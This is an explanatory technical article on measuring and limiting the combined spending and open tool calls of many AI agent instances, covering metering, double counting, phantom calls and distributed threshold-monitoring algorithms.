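# Tracking the total resource use of many AI agent instances without a shared clock or snapshot

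## What is being added up, and why no machine can read the total directly

An organisation that runs many AI agents at once usually wants to know how much they are currently spending in total and how many of their calls to outside tools are open. Both figures are sums of small parts held on many machines. The parts keep changing, and no machine can read all of them at the same instant. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of separate machines that work together by exchanging messages, have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and most of the methods for tracking agents come from that field.

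### The quantities and the machines

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task over many steps, choosing its actions along the way. An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and tool calls. A *tool call* is a request an instance sends to something outside the model, such as a database, a search service or a code runner, and it stays open until a result or an error comes back. A *site* is a machine or gateway that hosts or meters several instances and keeps their local count. The *coordinator* is the process that receives reports from the sites and keeps an estimate of the total.

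A *counter*, such as the money spent since midnight, only grows. A *gauge*, such as the number of open tool calls, rises and falls, and is much harder to add up.

The number of instances is also easy to confuse with the number of agents a company has on record. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, the company can see more than 500,000 agents internally, but these produce only a little over 65,000 responses a day for employees, or roughly one response per agent every eight days. Most of them are presumably idle at any given moment. Only running instances spend money and hold calls open, and their number can change without a person starting a new one because some agents build further agents, according to Mint.

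Fleets of running instances can still be large. In September 2026 OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents working on a single mathematics problem, at a cost its executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI says the effort lasted about 88 hours, during which the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens (the chunks of text by which model providers charge). That averages about 410,000 tokens a second.

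AI bills have exceeded plans at ordinary companies too. In *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, Angelo (2026) describes how the company used up its annual budget for AI coding tools after ranking its teams by how much they used them. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reports that another firm spent half a billion dollars in one month after setting no usage limits on its employees' licences for Claude, Anthropic's model. This is weaker evidence than the Uber case because it rests on a single consultant's account of an unnamed client.

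To compare the methods, take a fleet of 100 sites with 50 agent instances each, or 5,000 instances in all. The organisation allows the fleet $10,000 a day, which averages $100 per site or $2 per instance. The instances also share one tool that fails above 2,000 concurrent calls, an average of 20 per site. Both numbers are *limits*, values that the sum over all sites should not exceed. A single site may spend $300 or hold 60 calls open without harm, as long as the totals stay within the limits.

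### Two sites and two false totals

This example covers only two of the sites, A and B, and their open calls to the shared tool. Their proportional share of the 2,000 calls is 40. The times in the table come from an ideal clock that no machine in the fleet has.

| True time | Event | Open at A | Open at B | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00.000 | Starting position | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 12:00:00.100 | A closes 20 calls and sends B a message handing over the work | 10 | 10 | 20 |
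| 12:00:00.200 | B, having received the message, opens 20 calls | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 12:05:00.100 | A opens 20 calls to take the work back, then sends B a message to stop | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 12:05:00.200 | B, having received the message, closes 20 calls | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Suppose the coordinator reads A at 12:00:00.050 and B at 12:00:00.250. Each reading is 30, so it calculates a total of 60. The true total never exceeded 40 during that handover. Both readings are correct, but they were taken at different times, so the coordinator counted the work being handed over at both sites.

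Five minutes later it reads the sites in the same order with the same gap, A at 12:05:00.050 and B at 12:05:00.250. This time A has not yet opened its 20 calls and B has already closed its own, so the sum is 20, 10 from each site. The true total never fell below 40 during this second handover and reached 60 for a tenth of a second, so these readings would hide a real excess. The first pair would have triggered a false alarm.

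The gap of a fifth of a second can arise even when everything is working correctly. The coordinator may send both requests at the same instant, but one might take 50 milliseconds to reach A and the other 250 to reach B. The answers also take time to travel back, so even a sum of simultaneous readings would give the total at an earlier moment.

Telling both sites in advance to take a reading at 12:00:00.150 would not solve the problem, because each site would go by its own clock and the clocks disagree. If A's clock is 100 milliseconds fast and B's is 100 milliseconds slow, A takes its reading at a true time of 12:00:00.050 and B at 12:00:00.250, and the sum is again 60. Machines correct their clocks over the network, but the correcting messages are also delayed, so some disagreement remains.

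These problems affect counters much less. Because a counter only grows, each site's reading falls between its value at the time of the round's first reading and its value at the time of the last. The sum therefore lies between the true totals at those two times, and the error cannot exceed what the fleet spent between them. At an even pace, $10,000 a day is about 12 cents a second, so a gap of a fifth of a second hardly matters. But if all 5,000 instances each spent a cent a second during a burst, a ten-second gap would leave up to $500 in doubt. The sum of gauge readings has no such bounds. In the 12:00 case, every true total lay between 20 and 40, but the readings added up to 60.

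### What the order of messages can settle

The coordinator could have rejected both false totals without a better clock, because the sites had exchanged messages. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, points agent builders to the relevant idea, which Leslie Lamport published in 1978. Event x *happened before* event y if both took place at the same site and x came first, or if x was the sending of a message and y was its receipt. If x happened before y and y happened before z, then x also happened before z. If neither of two events happened before the other, they are *concurrent*, and the coordinator cannot tell from the record of messages which came first.

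Meiklejohn gives the example of a bug report. A triage agent assigns the bug to agent A, but agent B reads the original report before the assignment arrives and starts its own fix. The assignment and B's start are concurrent in this sense, and both agents do the same work.

In the table, we know that A closed 20 calls at 12:00 before B opened 20, because a message connects the two events. The reading of B was taken after B received that message, but the reading of A was taken before A sent it. Together, the readings describe a fleet in which B has received a message that A has not yet sent, which cannot have been true at any moment. The 12:05 readings fail for the same reason.

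A *consistent global state* avoids this. It combines one local state from each site, and for every event it includes, it also includes everything that happened before that event. The system could have been in such a state at some moment, given the order of messages. Snapshot algorithms collect consistent states from a running system, and vector clocks, a kind of timestamp, let us check whether a set of readings forms one.

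A total that "could have held" may still be false. Suppose no message linked A's closing and B's opening at 12:00. The sum of 60 would then belong to a consistent global state, since B might have opened its calls first, but it would still be false. The order of messages rules out impossible totals, but it can rule out many only where the sites communicate often. Agent instances working on separate tasks may exchange few messages or none.

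### Four tasks that need different methods

How much any of this matters depends on what the organisation wants the total for.

An operator may only want an estimate, for a dashboard or a forecast. An error of a few per cent then does little harm, and a reading that is ten seconds old is usually good enough. Some uses don't need a sum across the fleet at all. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, reports that Uber now lets its engineers see their own AI usage and cost per hour, which only requires tracking each person's use.

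Raising an alarm is a narrower problem than estimating, because the exact total doesn't matter while it is far below the limit. The sites can stay silent for most of the day and report more often as the total climbs, which saves many messages. In IT Brew's *Execs show 'growing concern' for AI costs, token consumption*, Scott Laliberte of the consultancy Protiviti describes a simple alarm on a single agent that prompts a person to decide whether the agent should continue after it has used $50,000 worth of tokens. One agent's alarm requires no adding up, but when 5,000 instances share one limit, no site's own count shows when the total has reached it.

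An alarm also does not stop the agents by itself. Most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if costs passed approved limits, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026). If the example fleet kept spending at its permitted rate for three days after the alarm, it would spend another $30,000, and a faster or more accurate alarm would not reduce that figure by much. The *overshoot* is the amount by which the true total passes the limit before the agents stop.

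Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the total is not enough for an organisation that must prevent any overshoot. Suppose 1,990 calls are open, every site has this correct figure, and there is room for ten more. If each of the 100 sites opens one call, the total rises to 2,090 and the tool fails, although no site broke a rule that it could check. Preventing this requires permission before each call starts, either from a central authority or through a share of the limit that the site already holds. Uber's cap of $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool, which Mint also reports, is an example of the second kind. It limits the company's monthly total to $1,500 times the number of employees times the number of tools, whether or not anyone adds up the bills.

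Finally, someone may have to determine afterwards whether the fleet exceeded a limit, perhaps because the shared tool failed at 12:05 and its owner wants to know whether the agents caused the failure. A counter such as spending never falls, so its final total shows whether it passed $10,000, once the last costs are in and the sites agree on which calls belong to which day. A gauge, however, can exceed its limit and fall back between two readings. The excess in the table lasted a tenth of a second, and the investigator has to reconstruct it from local records timestamped by clocks that disagree by more than that.

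### When one central counter is enough

To avoid false totals, organisations should first consider having one service hold the count of open calls, before trying anything more elaborate. Every instance must get permission from this service before each call. The service handles requests one at a time. If the count is below 2,000, it adds one and grants the call; otherwise it refuses or makes the instance wait. When the call ends, the instance notifies the service, which subtracts one.

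The service counts each call from before it opens until after it closes, so message delay can still make the count higher than the true number of open calls, which is safe, but never lower. This holds as long as every call goes through the service and a restart does not lose the count.

The load depends on how often calls start and end, and is often smaller than the size of a fleet suggests. If the example fleet held the full 2,000 calls open and each lasted two seconds on average, 1,000 calls would start and 1,000 would end every second, so the service would have to process 2,000 messages a second. One machine that keeps a number in memory can usually handle far more. OpenAI's 10,000 agents averaged fewer than nine messages a second over their 88 hours, although messages are not the same as tool calls. The security company Abnormal AI averages about 77,800 agent investigations a day, or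 less than one a second, on shared models and tools, according to its *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* (2026). Averages hide bursts, and an investigation may involve many calls, but one machine has enough spare capacity for both.

Delay is a bigger problem for some fleets, because every call now waits for a round trip to the service. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a ten-second model request becomes half a per cent slower, which nobody will notice, but a database lookup goes from 20 milliseconds to 70. The delay is worse when an organisation has sites on several continents, since the service will be far from some of them wherever it is located.

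The dependence on one service is harder to dismiss. When the service fails or a site loses its connection to it, the organisation must either stop the affected instances, even though the tool itself is working, or let them continue without permission, in which case the limit no longer holds. A standby copy shortens the interruption, but keeping its count current is a smaller version of the original problem. An instance that crashes during a call also makes the count wrong. It never reports that the call has ended, so the count stays one too high until something clears the entry.

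For the example fleet, with all 100 sites in one region and calls that last seconds, a central counter is probably the right choice for the tool limit. It works less well for spending. An open call adds exactly one to the gauge, but the cost of a model request isn't known until the model has finished its answer, so the service has to approve the request based on a guess and correct the total later.

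## Counting spending and open tool calls at each instance

Every method for totaling a fleet's usage relies on the counts kept at each instance, so any error in those counts passes into the total. Multiplying the number of running instances by an average is too inaccurate because usage varies so much between instances. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran one model on the same tasks in several *harnesses*, the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls. The model wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another. They also judged roughly 18% of the output tokens in their runs to be waste, such as restated plans and repeated lookups. A meter has to count those tokens too, because the provider charges for them.

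### Where to put the meter

An organisation can measure usage in the agents' own code, at a gateway that forwards their requests, or at the provider that answers them.

| Meter | What it records | What it misses | When the figure arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | Each call, with the task and step that caused it | Other programs on the same account; calls in progress when the process crashes | At the end of a call or of a whole run |
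| Gateway | Every request that passes through it, whichever program sent it | Requests that go straight to the provider; costs other than model calls | Seconds after a call ends |
| Provider | Every request it charges for | The task behind a request, unless the request carries a label; other suppliers' charges | Up to hours later |

The agent's code records the most detail, but its records are the easiest to lose. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, a guide to the company's library for building agents, describes the library's dollar figures as estimates based on a bundled price list. The estimates go wrong when prices change or when the installed version doesn't recognise a model, and Anthropic tells developers not to bill customers from them. If the agent process crashes, its final report may show zero for every cost.

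Outsiders also can't add measuring code to some agents. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, recorded 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls from ten agent applications. They could modify five of the applications. For the other five, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, they intercepted traffic with proxies and placed hooks in the sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent runs its commands.

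A gateway avoids most of this work. Zeng and colleagues connected their harnesses to one by changing the address each harness sent its model requests to and adding a header that named the task. One harness, OpenClaw, could not add headers, so they gave each of its tasks a separate proxy. A gateway can add little delay. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark of PayPal's gateway in which the median request took four milliseconds longer.

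An agent that holds a provider's key can bypass the gateway. PayPal prevents this by giving its agents only internal credentials, which the gateway exchanges for the provider's. Costs that don't come from model calls are harder to capture. In a machine-learning research agent that Chang and colleagues studied, sandbox charges, which a meter of model usage alone would miss, made up over 99% of the estimated cost of a request.

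The provider's records include requests that bypass the gateway, but they can arrive too late to act on. The coding-agent company Cursor groups its usage events by the hour, according to the thread *In SDK , sub agent token calculation* on its forum. In an hour, the example fleet spends about $417 at its permitted average pace, but it would spend $180,000 if all 5,000 instances each spent a cent a second.

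For the example fleet, the gateway is therefore the best place to keep the site's count, with labels from the agent's code and later corrections from the provider. Its records still need protection. PayPal first sent usage events through an in-memory queue and lost some without warning when the queue filled up, a server shut down, or a client disconnected early. It then moved the record to the gateway's access log, which gets an entry for every request, including interrupted ones. A gateway crash can now lose only a few seconds of entries.

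### What one model call costs

Suppose a request has a prompt of 12,000 tokens and a maximum output of 8,000 tokens. The provider charges $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million input tokens read from its cache, and $15 per million output tokens. These prices are illustrative.

Before the call, the site has only the prompt's length and the output limit. Excluding cache charges, the call can cost at most $0.036 for input and $0.12 for output, for a total of $0.156. A reservation would set aside that amount.

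After the call, the provider returns a usage report. Suppose it lists 12,000 input tokens, of which 10,000 came from the cache, and 4,000 output tokens. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) gives the cost of such a call as

C = (n_in − n_cached) × p_in + n_cached × p_cached + n_out × p_out,

where each n is a number of tokens and each p a price per token. The uncached input costs $0.006, the cached input $0.003 and the output $0.060, so the call costs $0.069, less than half the estimate.

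Cached tokens are parts of a prompt that the provider has already processed and stored. Chang and colleagues found that the share of input read from the cache ranged from about 1% in one application to 99% in another. At the prices above, the same 12,000-token prompt would cost about nine times as much in the first application as in the second. Storing text in the cache can also cost more than ordinary input. Some providers include cached tokens in the input count and others list them separately, so a meter that subtracts them from every input count will sometimes subtract them twice. Zeng and colleagues' proxy converts every report into the same four counts: uncached input, cache reads, cache writes and output.

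The output count can also be misleading, because reasoning models generate text that the user never sees but the provider charges for. According to *Token Budgets* (2026), these hidden tokens can be 5 to 50 times the visible output. If only 400 of the 4,000 output tokens in our example were visible, a meter that counted only the visible text would record $0.015 instead of $0.069.

Many models stream their answers piece by piece, and the true output count arrives only at the end. Anthropic's library attaches an output count to each message along the way, but this is a placeholder set before the model wrote its answer. *Token Budgets* warns that a client that cancels the stream may never receive the final usage report, although the provider still charges for the tokens. The safest approach is to keep the $0.156 estimate in the records, marked as provisional, until the provider's bill shows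 the actual charge.

Reported spending lags behind actual spending even without any faults. If all 5,000 instances have a request like this in progress, up to $780 of spending, nearly 8% of the daily limit, is missing from every usage report.

### Retries and repeated records

One call can use resources more than once. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a *call*, one request that the application needs answered, from an *attempt* to send it and from an *execution*, the work the model server does for an attempt. OpenAI's Python library retries a failed attempt twice by default, so one call can become three attempts even if the agent's code has no retry logic.

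Zhang and Wang overloaded vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, for just under two minutes. Their client gave up on each attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. At first, the server kept working on attempts the client had abandoned. New calls then arrived at only 0.6 times the server's capacity, but each created four executions, so the server received about 2.4 times as much work as it could finish. Counting only new calls would have wrongly suggested that the server had spare capacity.

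When vLLM did stop abandoned executions, its own counter of prompt tokens also left out a third to half of the tokens it had processed in the runs the researchers traced. The counter adds a prompt only when the first output token appears, and many executions ended before then. An organisation that runs its own models therefore can't rely on this counter to measure their full load.

The site also has to distinguish real repeats from duplicate records. For example, a call times out and the agent tries again. The provider charges for both attempts, and the logging system delivers the second attempt's record twice.

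| Record | Call identifier | Attempt identifier | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C7 | A1 | $0.05 |
| Second | C7 | A2 | $0.07 |
| Third | C7 | A2 | $0.07 |

Keeping one record per attempt gives the correct total, $0.12, because the provider charged for both attempts. Adding all three records gives $0.19, and keeping only one record per call gives $0.05 or $0.07.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two levels in a system for checking bills. Every attempt gets a new identifier, and retries also share a group identifier. An auditor requires exactly one receipt for each attempt that the provider accepted. This catches a bill that repeats one genuine receipt and omits another, which checking each receipt separately would miss.

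PayPal's gateway creates its own identifier for each request and ignores any that a client supplies, because a client that reused one could make a real charge look like a duplicate. But the gateway can't always determine which attempts belong to the same call. In Zhang and Wang's test, OpenAI's library numbered each retry but sent nothing to identify the call. It did resend any header that the developer had added, so the agent's code can supply a call identifier in a header.

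Anthropic's library can cause double counting in two more ways. When a model requests several tools at once, the library may produce several messages with the same identifier and usage, and the site should count only one. When an agent resumes an earlier session, the reported cost includes what the session had already spent. If the first run costs $2 and the second $3, the reports show $2 and $5, and adding them gives $7 instead of $5. The running total can also reset to zero when the application clears the conversation. If the site's counter must never decrease, the site has to detect the reset and add the new figure to the total from before it.

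### Open calls that never close

A site counts open calls the same way the central counter does, so an instance that crashes during a call leaves a *phantom call* in the count. Phantom calls accumulate. Suppose the example fleet starts 1,000 calls a second and the end of one in 10,000 is never reported. A new phantom call would appear every ten seconds, and after about five and a half hours there would be 2,000. The count would then be at the shared tool's limit even if no calls were open.

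The site can prevent this by keeping a list of open calls instead of a single number. Each entry holds the call's identifier and the time of the last *heartbeat*, a short message from the instance that the call is still running. If instances send one every five seconds and the site deletes an entry after 15 seconds of silence, there will usually be only one or two phantoms at a time. The site measures the silence on its own clock, so the clocks don't need to agree. A list also makes repeated end messages harmless, because the site can delete an entry only once.

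Expiry can cause the opposite error, a count that is too low. An instance may freeze for 20 seconds while its call stays open, and the site will remove the call even though it is still using the tool. A later heartbeat can restore the entry, but a crashed instance sends no heartbeat, even if the tool is still working on its request. The abandoned executions in Zhang and Wang's experiment were of this kind. A central counter can also fall below the true number if it subtracts a call when the client gives up rather than when the tool finishes.

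For a limit that protects a tool, it is therefore better to delete entries late. If the site waits ten minutes, the fleet carries about 60 phantoms, or 3% of the limit, which is acceptable when no call runs longer than ten minutes. Heartbeats matter more when calls can be long. PayPal's voice calls last up to 30 minutes, so the company uses an idle timeout to close abandoned connections. Its gateway also writes a log entry every few seconds for each open stream, which a monitor could use as a heartbeat.

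### Agents that start other agents

A total can miss the usage of a sub-agent, which is an agent started by another agent, or count it twice. Anthropic's library reports a token count called `usage`, which excludes sub-agents, and a total cost, which includes them. Suppose an agent spends $1 and each of its two sub-agents spends $2. The agent reports a total cost of $5. If the sub-agents also report their own spending, perhaps from other sites, adding all three reports gives $9.

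The simplest rule is to charge each attempt to the instance that made it. The request carries the identifiers of that instance's parent and of the original task, so the organisation can group the costs later without counting any twice. The parent's report of the whole family's cost is then only a check.

These labels need protection, since an agent could otherwise charge its work to another team. PayPal's gateway accepts signed tokens that name the user and the platform and can identify the workflow. It charges the user's budget no matter which platform sent the request, and a separate limit can cap the whole workflow.

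### What a reading once a second misses

Memory has no start and end messages to count, so a monitor has to sample it. *MemMux* (Muku, 2026) describes a program that does this for coding agents on one machine. Each agent is a tree of processes, since it may start a shell, tests and a browser, which can start others. Once a second, MemMux finds every process that descends from an agent and adds up their memory. Processes often share memory, so MemMux divides the shared part among them to avoid counting it more than once. If two processes share 100 MiB, it assigns 50 MiB to each.

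Muku tested MemMux with twelve agent trees of about 1.5 GiB each, on a machine with 15.3 GiB of memory and a budget of 7,500 MiB. MemMux delayed some agents and paused or restarted others, so only about five ran at once. The highest sampled total averaged 7,479 MiB over five trials. Without MemMux, all twelve ran, used about 15,000 MiB and pushed roughly 2 GiB more to disk.

A margin of 21 MiB is too small to show that the total never passed the budget, and Muku points out that a brief peak could have fallen between two readings. A large peak was unlikely in this run because the test agents were simple programs that held a steady amount of memory. Real agents are less steady. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded coding agents on 144 tasks and found bursts of memory use lasting one to two seconds. Memory changed by as much as 2.9 GB within one second, more than a hundred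 times MemMux's margin. They sampled once a second, so their figures may also miss the highest peaks.

Muku also tested whether MemMux could find processes that had detached from their agent, which would otherwise drop out of its total. It found all ten that he created, but these stayed alive for several seconds. MemMux can't trace a process that detaches before its first reading, no matter how long the process then runs, and it can miss one that detaches and ends between two readings.

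Sampling more often would catch more of these cases but use more CPU time. MemMux used 0.6% of CPU time with one agent and 1.5% with five, but 2.7% with ten, which is above its 2% target. The program rereads every process each second, and Muku suggests rereading only those that have changed. The kernel could also record the highest memory use, which would remove the doubt about short peaks.

Each site handles the start and end of every tool call, so it can already store the highest number of open calls in each minute without sampling. Adding up the sites' peaks gives only an upper bound on the fleet's peak, though. In both handovers between sites A and B, each site peaked at 30 calls, but the true total reached 40 in the first and 60 in the second.

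### Calls of unequal weight

A correct count of open calls can still be a poor measure of load. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *PeakBench*, collected about 1,200 tools and measured their use of processors, memory, network and disk. Tools with similar functions could differ greatly. The researchers calculate the load at time t as

L(t) = Σ rᵢ, summed over all calls i open at time t,

where rᵢ is the amount of a resource that call i uses. Counting calls is the special case in which every rᵢ equals one.

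They then simulated 300 workflows on machines of three sizes. Their overload score combines how far the load exceeded capacity with how long the excess lasted. Starting every call as soon as its inputs were ready took 8.6 seconds on average and gave a score of 5.9. Running one call at a time took 15.2 seconds and still gave a score of 2.9, because some calls exceeded the simulated machines' capacity even when run alone, and no limit on the number of open calls could have prevented those overloads.

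One model produced schedules that stayed within capacity in 74.9% of cases, whether or not it knew how long the calls would last. When it knew both the durations and how much processor time and memory each call needed, the figure rose to 87.6%.

The limit of 2,000 calls is right if the shared tool in the example fleet fails by running out of connections. If it runs out of memory instead, each site should add a call's expected memory when the call starts and subtract the same amount when it ends. The tool's name may not be enough to predict that amount. Zheng and colleagues found that peak memory for calls to one tool, the command line, varied by a factor of 13.7 depending on the command.

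## Raising an alarm when total spending nears a limit

An alarm on spending can work from old readings, because the money spent since midnight never falls. If site A last reported $80, it has spent at least $80 by now. The sum of the latest reports from all 100 sites is never more than the true total, however old the reports are and however far apart the clocks are. The coordinator can raise an alarm when this sum reaches a limit, without taking a snapshot. The alarm may sound late, but it can't sound before true spending has reached the limit.

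*Intermediate Value Linearizability* (Rinberg, 2020) applies the same property to counters that several processes update at once. Under the usual rule, a read that overlaps an update from 7 to 10 must return either 7 or 10. Rinberg's relaxed rule also allows the values in between, such as 8. If no process may ever wait for another, the number of steps per update grows with the number of processes under the usual rule, but updates can take a fixed number of steps under the relaxed rule.

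The counts must never fall, but they can in two cases. First, a site can replace a call's provisional charge with a smaller final one. The alarm should therefore use only final charges, which leaves out the calls in progress, worth up to $780. Second, the counters return to zero at midnight. A report from 23:59 that arrives a minute late would inflate the new day's total, so each report has to name its day.

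### Reporting less while the limit is far away

If each call costs two cents and the sites report every one, the coordinator receives 500,000 messages by the time the fleet has spent $10,000. Most of these messages are useless, since a single call hardly matters when the total is $3,000. Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi asked how few messages are enough in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, first presented in 2008.

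In their model, k sites exchange messages with a coordinator, and the messages arrive instantly. The coordinator must raise an alarm if the sum over all sites is at least τ and stay silent if it is at most (1 − ε)τ. Between those values it may do either. With an error tolerance ε of 5%, the example fleet's alarm must sound by the time total spending reaches $10,000 and must not sound at $9,500 or below.

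The obvious first attempt is to divide the limit equally among the sites. Yi's *Tracking Distributed Data* describes a rule in which no site sends a message until one has spent its share, τ/k, which is $100 here. Until then, the total must be below $10,000. When a site reaches $100, the coordinator collects all the counts and divides the remaining money equally again. This works well if the sites spend at similar rates. But if one site does all the spending, the first recalculation only lowers the share from $100 to $99, and the coordinator has to contact every site about 300 times before the total reaches $9,500.

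Cormode and colleagues avoid this by waiting for k signals before changing anything. With the earliest stopping point that the error tolerance allows, their algorithm for sums works as follows:

1. In round i, counting from zero, each site sends a signal for every tᵢ = τ/(2^(i+1) k) of new spending.
2. After k signals, the coordinator ends the round and tells every site to start the next one, which halves the signal size.
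3. Each site carries its unreported spending into the new round. If that amount already equals the new signal size or more, the site sends a signal at once.
4. The coordinator raises the alarm at the end of the first round in which the reported total exceeds (1 − ε)τ.

The third step is essential. When the first round ends, 99 sites may each have spent just under $100 but sent only one $50 signal. The true total could then be almost $9,950, although the signals account for only $5,000. If every site started again from zero, the fleet could spend another $2,500 before the next round ended.

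With the carrying over, the total always stays below τ until the alarm. The proof adds up three amounts at any moment in round i:

- Earlier rounds brought in k signals each, so the sites have already reported k(t₀ + … + tᵢ₋₁) = τ(1 − 1/2^i).
- The current round has brought in fewer than k signals, worth less than k × tᵢ = τ/2^(i+1).
- Each site holds less than tᵢ of unreported spending, so together the sites hold less than τ/2^(i+1).

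The last two amounts add up to less than τ/2^i, so the total is less than τ(1 − 1/2^i) + τ/2^i = τ.

For the example fleet, the alarm takes five rounds.

| Round i | Signal size | Reported total at the end of the round | True total at that moment is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $5,000 | $9,950 |
| 1 | $25 | $7,500 | $9,975 |
| 2 | $12.50 | $8,750 | $9,987.50 |
| 3 | $6.25 | $9,375 | $9,993.75 |
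| 4 | $3.125 | $9,687.50 | $9,996.88 |

The last column allows for almost one signal's worth of unreported spending at each of the 99 sites that didn't end the round. It ignores the few cents by which a single call can exceed the amount that triggers a signal. Stopping after four rounds could raise a false alarm, because $9,375 is below $9,500.

The sites send 100 signals in each round, or 500 in all. The coordinator sends a message to all 100 sites at the end of each round, which adds another 500. The last 100 of these can carry the alarm. The total is 1,000 messages instead of 500,000.

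Saving messages matters little for this fleet, because half a million messages a day is only about six a second, which one machine can easily handle. The better reason to use signals is that they are triggered by spending rather than by elapsed time. If each site reported every ten seconds, a burst could add $500 between readings, which would use up the alarm's whole 5% tolerance. The saving in messages becomes important when an organisation enforces thousands of limits at once, such as one for each customer, and every call counts towards several of them.

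A site that sends no signals may have spent nothing, or it may have lost its connection and still be spending. The coordinator can tell the difference only if the sites send regular heartbeats. If each of 100 sites sends one every ten seconds, that comes to 864,000 messages a day, far more than the algorithm saved. It is therefore sensible to include the current count in each heartbeat and keep the signals for fast spending between heartbeats.

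The alarm may also leave too little time to act. If it sounds at $9,687.50, the fleet can continue for 45 minutes at its permitted average pace, but for only about six seconds in a burst of $50 a second. Message delays shorten that time further. An organisation that needs a minute to stop its agents during such a burst should set τ at $7,000, not $10,000.

### How few messages could be enough

The round algorithm sends O(k log 1/ε) messages, where the O means "up to a constant factor". Every round uses the same number of messages and halves the remaining uncertainty, so a much tighter tolerance needs only a few more rounds. A tolerance of 1% takes seven rounds and 1,400 messages. An alarm exact to the cent takes at most 20 rounds, because $10,000 is a million cents and 20 halvings reduce a million to about one.

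No *deterministic* method, one that makes no random choices, can do much better. Suppose an opponent decides where the spending happens, and let g be the amount left before the limit. If each of the k sites could spend another g/k without sending a message, the total could reach the limit unnoticed. So at least one site must send a message before it has spent that much. The opponent directs all new spending to that site until it sends one, then does the same with the new value of g. The remaining amount therefore falls by at most 1/k of its value between messages. With 100 sites, the opponent can force about 300 messages as that amount falls from $10,000 to $500, so the round algorithm's 1,000 messages are within a factor of four of the minimum.

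Arackaparambil, Brody and Chakrabarti proved in *Functional Monitoring Without Monotonicity* that every deterministic method needs at least a constant times k log(1/ε) bits of communication. The earlier bound from Cormode and colleagues, k log(1/(εk)), is weaker and is of little use when ε is larger than 1/k, as it is here. Both bounds are for sums that never fall. Arackaparambil and colleagues found that sums that can fall allow almost no savings in communication in the worst case.

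Randomization can keep the number of signals from growing with the number of sites. In another method by Cormode and colleagues, each site makes a random draw whenever it has spent another ε²τ/(ck), where c is a constant, and sends a signal with probability 1/k. The coordinator raises the alarm after c/ε² − c/(2ε) signals. With more sites, the draws come more often but each is less likely to produce a signal, so a given amount of spending produces about the same number of signals from ten sites as from 10,000. To keep the probability of a wrong answer below δ, the coordinator can run several independent copies and follow the majority, which takes O(1/ε² · log 1/δ) signals in total.

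The random method is a poor fit for the example fleet. With the proof's constant, c = 96, and a 5% tolerance, it needs 37,440 signals, compared with 500 for the round algorithm. That constant comes from a cautious inequality, and a smaller one would work in practice. But even with c = 16, the method needs 6,240 signals, and the margin against a wrong answer is only about two standard deviations. With c = 96, the random method would send fewer signals than the round algorithm only if the fleet had more than roughly 7,500 sites.

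### Estimating the total throughout the day

The round algorithm gives a poor estimate of total spending for most of the day. When its first round ends, the total may be anywhere from $5,000 to $9,950. A dashboard may need a figure that is always within 5% of the current total.

Each site can report its count whenever it has grown by 5% since the last report. Each site's latest report is then within 5% of its true count, so the sum of the reports is within 5% of the true total. *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting* (Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer, 2025) credits this method to Keralapura, Cormode and Ramamirtham. It requires O(k/ε · log N) communication, where k is the number of sites, ε is the relative error (5% here) and N is the final number of events. No deterministic method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

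If each site in the example fleet makes 5,000 two-cent calls in a day, it sends about 125 reports, for 12,500 across the fleet. Many of these reports cover small amounts, since each site sends 21 of them while spending its first 42 cents. An operator who can accept a sum that is up to $500 too low all day could instead have each site report after every $5 of spending, which takes 2,000 messages.

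Huang, Yi and Zhang (2011), in *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks*, reduced the communication needed for percentage accuracy to O(√k/ε · log N). Their method needs less communication because the sites' errors partly cancel. When the total is near $10,000, a 5% tolerance allows an error of $500. With 100 sites, a deterministic method has to keep each site's error to about $5, because every estimate might be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are random and independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the error of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of sites. Each site may then be wrong by about $50, since √100 × $50 = $500.

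To get such errors, each site sends its exact count with probability p after every call. The coordinator estimates the site's current count as

estimate = last reported count − 1 + 1/p,

because a site makes 1/p − 1 further calls on average after its latest report. If a site has never reported, the coordinator uses zero. Huang and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average and has a variance of at most 1/p². The variance of the sum is therefore at most k/p², and choosing p = √k/(εn), where n is the current total number of calls, gives a standard deviation of at most εn. At 500,000 calls, p is 1 in 2,500, so a site reports about once for every $50 it spends. Raising p by a constant factor keeps the error within εn with 90% probability at any given moment. To be right throughout the day, the coordinator has to run several copies and take their median.

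The method also needs the coordinator to send messages to the sites, because p has to fall as the fleet's total grows. A site's own count of 1,000 calls doesn't show whether it is the only active site or one of 100 equally busy ones, and the right reporting rate is 100 times higher if it is the only one. Huang and colleagues proved that if only the sites can send messages, random choices don't reduce the number of messages by more than a constant factor.

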